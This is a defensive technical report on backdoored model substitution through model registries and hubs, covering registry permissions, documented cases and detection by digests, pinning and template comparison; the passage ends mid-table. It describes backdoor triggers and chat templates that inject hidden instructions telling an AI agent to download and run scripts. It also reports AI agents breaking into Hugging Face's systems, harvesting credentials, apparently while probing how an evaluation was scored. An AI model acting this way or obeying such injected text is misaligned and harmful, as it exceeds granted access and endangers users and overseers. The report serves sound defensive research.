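# Backdoored model substitution through a model registry, and how it can be detected

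## What a model registry does and what write access allows

In backdoored model substitution, an attacker replaces an organisation's approved machine-learning model with one that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, but an answer of the attacker's choosing when a particular pattern appears. The attacker can make the swap in the model registry, where the organisation stores its trained models and from which its deployment systems fetch what they run, without breaking into the server that runs the model. Anyone with write access to the registry, meaning permission to add, overwrite or relabel its contents, can change what those systems load. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) includes the replacement of a model with something malicious among the supply-chain risks it describes, and attackers have already exploited some of those risks.

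### One model from training to loading

A team at a bank might train a classifier on past card payments so that it can sort payments into fraudulent and legitimate. Training produces an artefact, which is a file or, more often, a folder of files containing the model's weights and whatever else the software needs to run it. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The team then runs the classifier on payments it held back from training and compares the answers with what really happened. This is standard-input testing, which means evaluating a model on held-out data or benchmarks that resemble normal use.

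If the results are good, the team registers the model. In MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models, each registered model has a name, and every new artefact registered under that name gets the next version number. A label is a movable name that points to one of these versions. MLflow and Google both call it an "alias", and Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* compares it to a branch name in the version-control system Git, which also stays the same while what it points to changes.

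Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, the manual for a commercial registry built on MLflow, uses a fraud model as its example. Someone copies a version of the model from a staging area to a production area, runs any remaining validation there, and gives the copy the label "Champion", which is called "production" here. The bank's server requests the fraud model with the label "production" and loads whichever version the label points to at that moment. The team can therefore release a retrained classifier by moving the label, without changing the server's code. According to Databricks, a scheduled job that loads a model by its label picks up the new version on its next run.

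People assign version numbers and labels, but a digest is computed from the file itself. A cryptographic hash function turns the file's bytes into a short fingerprint, and changing any byte changes the fingerprint. Hashing each file in a folder and then hashing the list of results gives a digest for the whole folder. A server configured to load "production" loads whatever the registry currently has under that name, while a server configured with a digest loads those exact bytes or doesn't start. Comparing digests shows whether a file has changed, not whether it is free of backdoors, and the comparison is reliable only if the earlier digest is stored where the attacker cannot rewrite it.

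### The gap between testing and loading

The team tests a version once. Servers load it again and again.

KServe, a widely deployed open-source platform for serving models, shows how exposed the loading step can be. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes its prevailing set-up, in which a helper program downloads the model from storage when a server starts. The program uses a reference that can change, and the result is "verified against nothing". The download also happens after all of the platform's admission decisions. Without an optional cache, every new copy of the server downloads the model afresh. So the bank may test its classifier on Monday, fetch it on Tuesday because traffic has risen, and fetch it again on Friday after a crash. If somebody swaps the file on Wednesday, Friday's server runs a model that nobody at the bank has tested.

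Moving the check closer to loading does not automatically help. A platform could check the version a label points to when it admits a new server, but if the server then downloads by label a few minutes later, the label may point to a different version. Kliukovkin makes this point about KServe, and security engineers call the general problem a gap between time of check and time of use. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes checking models at the last moment, assumes that an attacker may tamper with a model at any point before it reaches the graphics processor's memory, including in transit, at the hub that distributes it or on the user's own storage.

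Registries let users record that a model version has passed its tests. MLflow suggests using a tag such as "validation_status: approved". But in Databricks' registry, the model's owner or anyone with permission to apply tags can set it even if no test has been run. The tag also remains if someone changes the stored file without changing the version number.

### What a writer can change

"Write access" covers several different powers, and they leave different traces.

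Someone who can overwrite a stored file can leave its name, version number and label unchanged. Overwriting the file may require access to the storage behind the registry rather than to the registry's own controls. The version history then looks normal, but the file's digest no longer matches the one from the day of testing.

Adding a version is more visible because a new number appears in the list. If servers load models by label or by a fixed version number, adding a version also doesn't change what they load, so the attacker still has to get the label moved.

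Moving a label leaves every artefact's digest unchanged, so a search for altered files finds nothing. To detect the move, the defender has to know which version should be labelled "production". A label can sometimes move as a side effect of another action. On Google Cloud, a request that names no version gets the one labelled "default", and if someone deletes that version, the label moves automatically to the next most recent one. Someone with permission to delete versions can therefore sometimes choose which version runs.

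Many registries bundle these powers together. In Databricks' example, the people who can copy a model into production can also move the labels there, which the manual presents as a simplification because it requires no further rules. An older release of MLflow required the same "update" permission to create a version, change its stage and set its tags. Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions* describes a single grant that lets its holder register, edit, version, deploy and delete models, and an administrator can give that grant to every service account in a project. One stolen password or token could then be enough for the whole substitution. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes finer-grained permissions in newer releases, with separate grants for a registered model and for the versions inside it.

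If adding and promoting versions require separate permissions, an attacker who can only add versions needs somebody else to promote one. This helps, but less than it seems to, because a colleague who reviews the new version will probably run the standard tests, and a well-made backdoored model passes them.

### Backdoor, trigger and the two numbers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be any pattern, phrase or condition the attacker chooses. For the fraud classifier, it might be a combination of field values, each ordinary by itself. Suppose the bank has 10,000 held-out payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and makes a copy of those 200 with the trigger added. The figures below are invented to show how the measures work.

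| | Without the trigger: payments classified correctly | With the trigger: frauds passed as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9,810 of 10,000 (98.1%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Substituted model | 9,806 of 10,000 (98.1%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |

The left column gives clean accuracy, a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The right column gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. The original model's rate is 6% because it misses some fraud even without a backdoor, and this is the baseline for judging the backdoored model's 98%.

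Testing on standard inputs fills in the left column, where the two models differ by four payments in ten thousand. Retraining the clean model could easily change the result by more than that. The models differ much more in the right column, but the bank can fill it in only if it knows the trigger or its test data happens to contain it.

### Three places to hide

A model's folder can contain hostile behaviour in code that runs when software loads the model, in the files around the model, or in the weights. A defence that works for one may be useless for another.

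Code that runs when a model is loaded is closest to ordinary malware. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save PyTorch models, stores instructions that the loading software follows to rebuild the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can import and call functions, so opening a file can run an attacker's program before the model makes any predictions. Hugging Face, which operates a large public model hub, runs an antivirus program on uploaded files and lists the functions each pickle file would import, without executing the file. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) names several other tools that search for dangerous imports in the same way. These checks can miss attacks, as Hugging Face warns its users, but the file does at least contain malicious code that a scanner could find.

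The files around the model include configuration, the wrappers that prepare inputs and process outputs, and, for a language model, the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) treats this layer as a target separate from the weights and the training pipeline. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by altering only the template, leaving the weights of eighteen language models unchanged. With the trigger present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, while prompts without it showed no measurable loss. This experiment found the same pattern as the bank's table. The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning on the example they documented. The scanners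 were working properly but had not been designed to judge instructions in a template.

A template is readable text, and Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it line by line with the original provider's published version to expose the added condition. But companies often customise templates for good reasons, and a plain comparison flags all of those changes too.

A backdoor in the weights contains no such text. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model learned during training, not code that the computer executes. A malware scanner compares a file with known malicious patterns, and an import scanner lists the functions the file would call, but backdoored weights call no functions and no single value in them is malicious. They can have the same format and size as the clean weights and differ in only some of the values. The backdoor behaviour appears only when the model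 processes an input that contains the trigger.

For the same reason, a safer file format solves only part of the problem. The safetensors format prevents the attack that runs code on loading, but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it does not address malicious behaviour by the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise says that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding poisoned models requires new methods. A clean scan is evidence that the file is safe to load, but it is hardly any evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

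### The attacker and the defender

From here on, the attacker can write to the registry or the storage behind it, and supplies finished weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes nearly the same attacker: a malicious maintainer, or someone using a compromised publishing account, who can read and replace the weight file but can't access the victim's private training data or watch the model in use. Attacking smaller models doesn't take much computing power, and the paper's experiments at that scale ran on consumer hardware.

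The attacker also needs the trigger to reach the deployed model, which for the fraud classifier may only require making a payment. This report assumes the attacker cannot rewrite the server's configuration. Someone who can do that can make the server load a different model or skip its checks, and no precaution in the registry will prevent it.

Much of the research on backdoors is about data poisoners, who are weaker attackers than someone with write access to a registry. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) similarly distinguishes an attacker who slips bad examples into a developer's fine-tuning data from one who releases pretrained weights that already contain the backdoor. A data poisoner can influence the model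 only through examples, which the victim may filter out or the clean data may outweigh, and the victim runs the training. A registry writer controls the training of the replacement model and can measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate before uploading it. Results from data poisoning experiments may therefore understate what a registry writer can achieve. Cleaning the bank's training data does not help against a substituted model, because that model may not have been trained on it.

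In one respect, though, an attacker who writes to the registry is easier to catch than a data poisoner, because the server loads a different model from the one the bank approved. When a data poisoner succeeds, the bank itself trains, tests and approves the backdoored model, so every digest matches. A bank that keeps a trusted copy, a version it knows to be untampered and stores outside the attacker's reach, can find an altered file by comparing digests, without knowing anything about triggers. It also needs a reliable record of which version it approved, because every retraining legitimately changes a fraud model, so a new digest is not suspicious in itself.

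Someone who downloads a stranger's model usually has no trusted copy to compare it with. The publisher's digest can show that the download arrived intact, but if the publisher planted the backdoor, the digest matches the backdoored file. The downloader has to judge the model from its behaviour and weights alone, which is much harder than the bank's problem.

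## Cases in which outsiders could overwrite stored models

Substituting a model requires write access, which outsiders could have obtained at several large registries and platforms between 2023 and 2026. Researchers found and reported most of the security gaps described here, but in July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face before anyone had noticed a gap. Nobody has reported an altered model in any of these cases, though in some it isn't clear that anyone could have detected one.

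### Leaked tokens at Hugging Face, 2023

Software usually identifies itself to a model hub with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the token gets its permissions. Developers sometimes publish code with tokens left in it. In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens and found 1,681 that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*).

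The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware. This access must often have been read-only, because Lasso counted 655 users' tokens with write permission, and only 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 gave write access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, language models with millions of downloads. Lasso could also write to 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and could read more than ten thousand private models. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* gives the 655 as a number of organisations, which overstates the leak's extent.

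To demonstrate its access, Lasso created an empty repository called "test" inside Meta's Llama organisation. It reports no change to any existing model. The experiment therefore showed that a stranger could add something under Meta's name, but the claim that a stranger could have overwritten Llama 2 rests on the token's permissions. It also doesn't show whether anyone else had found the same tokens earlier and used them to change a model. The tokens were public, and Lanyado gives no figure for how long they had been.

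Lasso warned the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face told TechTarget that none of the exposed tokens was still valid. Hugging Face had already partly retired an older type of token that belonged to a whole organisation. These tokens could no longer write, but only the Python library on the user's own machine blocked logins with them, and Hugging Face's servers still accepted them for reading. Lasso used one to download a private Microsoft model. After Lasso's report, Hugging Face removed the old tokens' read access too. Lanyado also urged the company to search continuously for leaked tokens and revoke them, as GitHub does with its own.

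Revoking a token helps only after someone has noticed the leak. Giving each token only the permissions its task requires, a practice called least privilege, limits the damage before then. The bank's server needs to read one fraud model, the training job needs to add new versions of it, and the release job needs to move the "production" label. If each has its own token with only those permissions, a stranger who finds the server's token can copy the fraud model but can't replace it. About two in five of the tokens Lasso found had write permission, which a program that only downloads models doesn't need.

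Registries offer some of the controls for this. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes several permission levels, starting with READ, which allows only reading. Higher levels add the rights to use, update, delete and manage. Administrators have to enable this system when they start the server, so a team that never did so has no permissions to restrict.

### Container registries without a login

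Many organisations deliver software as container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. If the program uses a model, the image may include it. The container registry that stores the images then also serves as a model registry, possibly without anyone at the organisation thinking of it as one.

In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser report a scan of the internet's public IPv4 addresses for the security company Trend Micro. They found 8,817 container registries that should have been private but asked for no login, and 6,259 of them (71%) appeared to accept uploads. The article is undated, but its comparison with 2023 figures suggests the scan took place in 2024.

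The wording is "appeared to" because Oliveira and Fiser uploaded nothing and judged from how each server responded to different types of request. An independent researcher they cite did upload harmless images, and succeeded at 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%). The two scans covered different sets of registries, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the indirect method doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

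Oliveira and Fiser looked more closely at 3,579 registries and found 480 AI-related images, which contained 1,453 distinct models. Their earlier work had found no such images in 2023. They don't report how many of the models were in writable registries, and the registries that held models may not have been typical, so we can't conclude that strangers could have replaced 71% of the models, or about a thousand. Some of the registries that held models belonged to companies that sell surveillance systems to cities, and their models were for spotting traffic violations, recognising faces and analysing crowds. Oliveira and Fiser withhold the companies' names.

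Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks. An ONNX file has no built-in signature or integrity check, so someone can edit its weights and the file will still be valid. In their own mock-up, the researchers took an image from a registry, altered the model inside and put the image back under its old name. They don't report the altered model's clean accuracy or attack success rate. The exercise therefore shows that an attacker could replace a stored model this way, but not how effective a backdoor in it would be.

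According to Oliveira and Fiser, the surveillance companies' registries were found before any attacker had used them, but they don't explain how they know. Their list of common faults in container registries includes audit logs that aren't switched on. Without a log or earlier digests, an owner would have had little to check.

No patch could fix this, because the registry software was working as its owners had configured it. Each owner had to require a login and take the registry off the public internet. The article does not report how many did.

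### A permission check missing from MLflow

CVE-2026-2651, published on 25 May 2026 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, affected MLflow servers that had logins and permissions. An MLflow server can handle files on its users' behalf, and large files may be uploaded in several parts. For ordinary uploads, the server checked whether the user had permission to write to that particular artefact, but it didn't check this when the file came in parts.

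The user had to log in, according to the security company SentinelOne, but any valid account would do. The "outsider" could be a colleague from another team, or someone with that colleague's password. Giving every user the narrowest permission available would not have protected this route, because the server never checked permissions there.

MITRE's catalogue entry, *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The score assumes an attacker with a low-privilege account and a victim who then takes some action, such as loading the altered model. The day after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that a proof of concept existed, but it did not mark the flaw as already in use by attackers. Nobody knows how many organisations were exposed, since they run MLflow on their own servers, and none of the advisories reports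 a changed model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2651* states that no Red Hat product includes an affected version.

The catalogue's description is inconsistent about which versions are affected. It lists all versions up to and including 3.10.1.dev0 as vulnerable, but gives 3.10.0 as the version with the fix. In Python's numbering, a ".dev0" build is an early preview of the release whose number it carries, so 3.10.1.dev0 comes after 3.10.0, and the vulnerable range includes the version listed as fixed.

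The databases that track individual software packages support the first half. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2220* (2026) lists both 3.10.0 and 3.10.1 as affected and gives 3.11.0rc0, a test version of the next release, as the first safe one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) puts the fix one test version later, at 3.11.0-rc.1. MLflow's own notes for 3.10.1 don't mention the fix, which is consistent with both databases, although the notes only summarize the changes. The difference between the databases doesn't matter in practice. An administrator should treat everything before 3.11 as vulnerable and install the full release 3.11.1 or newer. An administrator who relied on the catalogue's last sentence would have stopped at 3.10.0 and probably stayed exposed.

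The security company Miggo examined the patch and found that it applies the same permission check to multipart uploads as to other artefact operations. The notes in *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* also list a fix that enforces permissions on one of the model download routes, so the upload route wasn't the only one that developers had left out of the permission checks.

Updating MLflow fixes the vulnerability but doesn't restore models that someone overwrote before the update, so the new release will still serve the replacements. An organisation that ran an affected version needs to compare its stored models with the digests recorded when it approved them.

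### Predictable storage names in Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for training and running models. When a customer uploads a model to the Vertex AI registry with Google's Python library, the files first go to a storage area called a bucket, and Google's service collects them from there. Bucket names must be unique across all Google Cloud customers, so if the software chooses a bucket's name by a fixed rule, a stranger can work out the name and claim it before the customer does.

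Google disclosed one flaw of this type on 20 February 2026. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes it as a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that let an attacker with no credentials steal or poison another customer's models and run code in that customer's environment. The flaw first appeared in version 1.21.0, and Google fixed it in 1.133.0. OSV's *GHSA-wh2j-26j7-9728* (2026) rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10. Google told customers they didn't need to do anything.

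On 5 March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same type of mistake in another part of the library. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* lists versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected. Both are newer than the release that fixed the February flaw, so a customer who had updated promptly was still exposed.

This time the weakness was in the step that uploads models to the registry. The library checked that a bucket with the expected name existed, but not that it belonged to the customer. If a stranger had claimed the name, the customer's model went into the stranger's bucket. In Unit 42's test, Google's service collected the file about 2.5 seconds after it was uploaded. The researchers had replaced it a second earlier, and the upload looked normal to the customer.

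In this case the customer uploaded the wrong model to its own registry, and the attacker never had write access there. This is another example of the gap between checking a model and using it. Neither narrow permissions nor a well-guarded registry would have prevented the switch, because it took place outside the registry.

The flaw could affect customers only if they had not specified a bucket and their default bucket did not yet exist in that region. Unit 42 does not say how many customers were exposed. It saw no exploitation in the wild, according to The Hacker News (2026), though an outside company has a limited view of other people's uploads.

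Unit 42's replacement file ran code when Google's service loaded it, but did not contain backdoored weights. Code execution was probably the more realistic threat, because a good backdoored substitute has to match the original on ordinary inputs, and an attacker who first sees the original two and a half seconds before the deadline has almost no time to make one. The code captured credentials that let the researchers read models from other deployments in their test environment.

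Google fixed the upload flaw in two steps. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random element to the bucket's name so strangers couldn't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing check on who owns the bucket. Customers had to install these versions themselves, and Unit 42 also advises them to specify their own bucket.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

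In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process datasets. The intruder then gained wider control, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. AI agents carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model powered them, but OpenAI later reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably been responsible.

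Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and software packages, which it described as "verified clean".

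According to its disclosure, Hugging Face ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to establish a timeline of the attack, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The disclosure doesn't explain how the company checked the models. Investigators could have searched the log for writes to model repositories, compared the stored files with earlier digests, or done both. Comparing digests could reveal changes even if the log had missed the writes that made them.

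Neither phrase means that the intruder was unable to change a model. To establish that, Hugging Face would have to show that none of the stolen credentials or the machines the intruder controlled could write to the storage where models are kept. Hugging Face doesn't claim this in its disclosure or list what the credentials allowed. If the intruder did have write access, the models' safety depended on the intruder choosing not to change them, and the evidence that they weren't changed depends on the quality of the search.

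The research organisation METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how an evaluation was scored, which makes tampering with other people's models less likely. But this is evidence only about motive, so a company that downloaded a model from the hub that weekend would still do well to compare its copy with one from the week before.

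Hugging Face closed the two routes that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run, and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

### Which of the five would have left a trace

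An access log, or audit log, records who made each request, when, and what they asked for. The table shows what a log would probably have contained if someone had used each opening to replace a model. The entries are inferences from how each opening worked, since nobody has published logs of an actual replacement.

| Case | Where the write would appear | Name attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked Hugging Face tokens | The hub's log | The token's rightful owner |
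| Open container registries | The registry's log, if the owner had switched it on | None, only an internet address |
| MLflow | The server's log, if it records users and files | The account that logged in |
| Vertex AI upload flaw | The log of the attacker's own bucket | The attacker's, out of the customer's sight |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's internal logs | Probably the service whose credentials the intruder used |

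The attack on MLflow would have left the clearest trace, because the attacker had to log in and then write to a model that the account had no permission to change. A defender who knows which accounts may write to which models can search for such unauthorized writes. The server would not have raised an alarm by itself, because it had accepted the request as valid.

When someone uses a leaked token to overwrite a model, the log entry looks like routine work by a trusted colleague. To catch it, somebody would have to notice an unfamiliar address or an odd hour, or ask the colleague. Tokens with narrow permissions also make detection easier. If only the release job's token can write, and the job always runs from the same machine, a write from any other machine stands out. If one token is used for everything, there is no normal pattern to compare the write with.

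The Vertex AI customer would have had the hardest time finding evidence of the overwriting, because it happened in the attacker's bucket. The customer's own storage log would contain no write at all, even though the customer had uploaded a model. That missing write is the clue, but few people search logs for missing entries.

Hugging Face had the logs in 2026 and discovered the intrusion through automated monitoring of them. However, an intruder with that much control over a machine may be able to alter logs stored on it, so defenders need to send copies to a system where the machine's credentials can't be used to alter them. It also helps to record the digest of every file written. An entry with only a time and a name shows that a model changed, but a digest lets a defender check whether the file now in storage is the one the entry describes.

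Logs also have to go back far enough. OSV lists every earlier release of MLflow, back to 0.0.1, as affected by the missing check. Even if the flaw was introduced later than that, it probably existed for much longer than the ninety days that an organisation might keep its logs.

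## Models replaced behind an unchanged name

A public model hub gives an attacker ways to replace a model without stealing anyone's write permission. If the owner of the account that hosts a model closes it, a stranger may be able to claim the model's name. An account's owner can also upload different files under the same name after other people have checked the original ones.

### Account names that strangers could claim

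A model's name on Hugging Face combines the publishing account's name with the model's own, as in Author/ModelName. Developers put this name in their code, and the software downloads whatever the hub has under it. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) examines what happens to these names when the account disappears.

When an organisation deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. Anyone could register it, create a model with the same name as the old one, and receive the requests meant for the original. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account while other companies' diagnostic software still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry, the next person to register the name DentalAI can choose what that software loads.

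A substitution is harder to notice after a transfer than after a deletion. After a deletion, every request fails with a "not found" error until somebody claims the name, and an engineer may look into it. Suppose instead that another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working, even after DentalAI deletes its old account. But if a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, that model takes priority over the redirect, and the diagnostic software switches to the substitute without any requests failing.

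Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that fetched models under names anyone could claim, and found it in thousands of repositories, some of them well known. Many of these repositories may use the same few models, so the number of claimable names could be much smaller. They also found claimable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a team checking its own code might not think to look.

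### The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure

Cloud platforms also fetch models from Hugging Face by name. Customers of Google's Vertex AI can deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue called Model Garden, where a green tick means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Saraf and Balassiano found several models that had the tick although their author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the missing accounts, uploaded their own model under the old name and deployed it through Vertex AI.

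Their model contained code that opened a connection back to their servers and gave them a command line on the machine running the model. On Vertex AI, this machine was a container with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud. They did the same with a model from the catalogue of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. There the code gained the same permissions as the deployed model's server, which an attacker could have used to gain initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the code from both models afterwards.

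Both demonstrations delivered a program that ran when the platform deployed the model. Neither put a backdoor in the weights, and Saraf and Balassiano didn't test whether a substitute model could match the original on ordinary inputs. An attacker could have delivered backdoored weights the same way, because the platforms fetched whatever was stored under the model's name.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them. The scan should leave an attacker about a day to claim an abandoned name. It would miss a name that someone has already claimed, because that name has an author again, so Google would also have to check that the account still belongs to the original owner. Saraf and Balassiano don't say whether Google does this.

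They also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face. When they published in September 2025, they described no change at either company and wrote that the risk still existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentions a change only at Google. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also listed several models with claimable names. Its users could load a substituted model without visiting Hugging Face.

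### Files that changed days after upload

In the second case, nobody took over an account. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, on behalf of the security project malspark. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day. The "victims" in the title are these downloads. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

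All five repositories contained GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. A single GGUF file contains the weights, the settings and the chat template. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files, so the scan found about one malicious repository in 45,000 of that type.

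An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which made up 1,946 of the downloads according to the figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It advertised both as "uncensored" models and had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file contained, after the weights, a Windows program that steals passwords and gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Software that loads GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so the program did nothing and the model worked normally. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced both, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates added a message, hidden from users, that instructed the model to begin every answer with a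 command. If a user ran that command in a Windows terminal, it would extract the program from the model file and start it.

A tester who examined either model on the day it was uploaded would have found an ordinary template and normal answers. If the tester had then approved the model by name, everyone who downloaded it after the change would have received the new template under the approved name. The first test would have missed the command only because the template had not yet changed. After the change, the command appeared in every answer, so a second test would have found it immediately.

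Malware scanning also helped little on the first day. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have missed the program. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners look for. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alarm in Düzgün's tests. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the two models has nine billion parameters according to its name, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

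A GGUF file's header shows where the weights end, so from the beginning a tool could have compared that point with the file's length and reported any extra data, whatever it contained. Düzgün has published a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for such data and for hostile templates. People who downloaded the models before 26 November still have the Windows program on their computers, but not the template that leads users to start it.

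### An ordinary phrase as the trigger

The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and contained identical copies of a small language model marketed to security specialists. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the model's chat template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools. The attack worked only if the user had given an agent access to the computer's command line and the model obeyed the instruction. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

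Fogel and colleagues had tested conditional templates like this one in experiments, including some that hijacked an agent's tools. The timdedid models are evidence that someone has now published such a template to attack people.

Backdoor triggers are often rare phrases, so that ordinary tests don't activate them by accident. The trigger here, "What is", appears in so many questions that almost any benchmark would have activated it. But testers usually score a model's answers without connecting it to a command line, and the inserted instruction didn't appear in the chat window, so they might have noticed nothing, or only a few odd answers. They would have been more likely to notice the backdoor if they had recorded the full text the model received after the template formatted it.

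A scanner that examines only the weights would have missed both groups, because the timdedid attack was entirely in the template and Mir2k used the template and the space after the weights. Düzgün's tool can remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. Switching to the safetensors format would have prevented only the use of the space after the weights, since its loading software rejects a file with anything there. Models in that format still have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

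### What others could confirm

Most of what we know about the five repositories comes from Düzgün, but KIberblick independently checked part of the account. It queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found that the company had disabled all five. It also found a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another site that distributes models. The copy had the same digest that Düzgün had published for the malicious file, and its page showed 173 downloads.

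The match confirms that a file Düzgün described was in circulation, and that removing a model from one hub doesn't remove its copies elsewhere. But KIberblick checked only the digest and didn't download or run the model, so the account of what the files do still comes from one source.

Faisal writes that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, but doesn't quote the company. More than a year earlier, in June 2025, the AI security company Pillar Security (2025) had told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about this type of attack, which hides instructions in templates. According to Pillar, their replies indicated that they didn't consider this a direct vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models.

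### Pinning a revision and comparing templates

Pinning means telling the software to load one exact revision of a model. Hugging Face stores models as Git repositories, and Git gives every saved state an identifier computed from its contents. A developer who includes this identifier in the request gets the files from that revision or an error. A branch name doesn't give the same protection, because its owner can move it to another revision, like the bank's "production" label.

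SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that a pinned request still fetches the trusted version after an account name changes hands. This seems too optimistic, because a pin can't restore a model that its owner has deleted, and the new account holder's repository wouldn't contain the old revision. The download would probably fail, which is inconvenient but much safer than loading the new account holder's model. A team needs its own copy to keep its system running, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking the model and then copying it to controlled storage.

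Pinning a revision also doesn't control what its files download when they run. In May 2026, attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model into a similarly named repository and added a script that installed malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the script looked up its next command on a public web page. The attackers could therefore change the malware without changing the repository, even for users who had pinned the revision. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number to make the repository look trustworthy.

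The line-by-line comparison that Fogel and colleagues suggest also works between old and new versions of the same template. For Mir2k's models, repeating it at each update would have exposed the added message on 26 November. The reports mention no clean earlier version of the timdedid template, so a defender would have had to compare it with the template from the model's original developer.

PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that can do some of this work. It runs a file's template on a fixed set of conversations and reports where the resulting prompts differ from those of the source model. The tool does not flag changes that have no effect on the prompt, but it would miss a change that takes effect only under a condition none of its conversations meets. Whichever method defenders use, they should extract the template from the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that an attacker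 could make the hub's web page display a clean template while the file contained a malicious one.

The last row of the table is hypothetical. It shows what these methods would do against an update that changed only the weights.

| Case | Pinning a revision checked on the first day | Comparing with the previous template | Comparing with the original developer's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed account name | Prevents the switch; the download probably fails | Works only if the attacker changed the template | Works only if the attacker changed the template |
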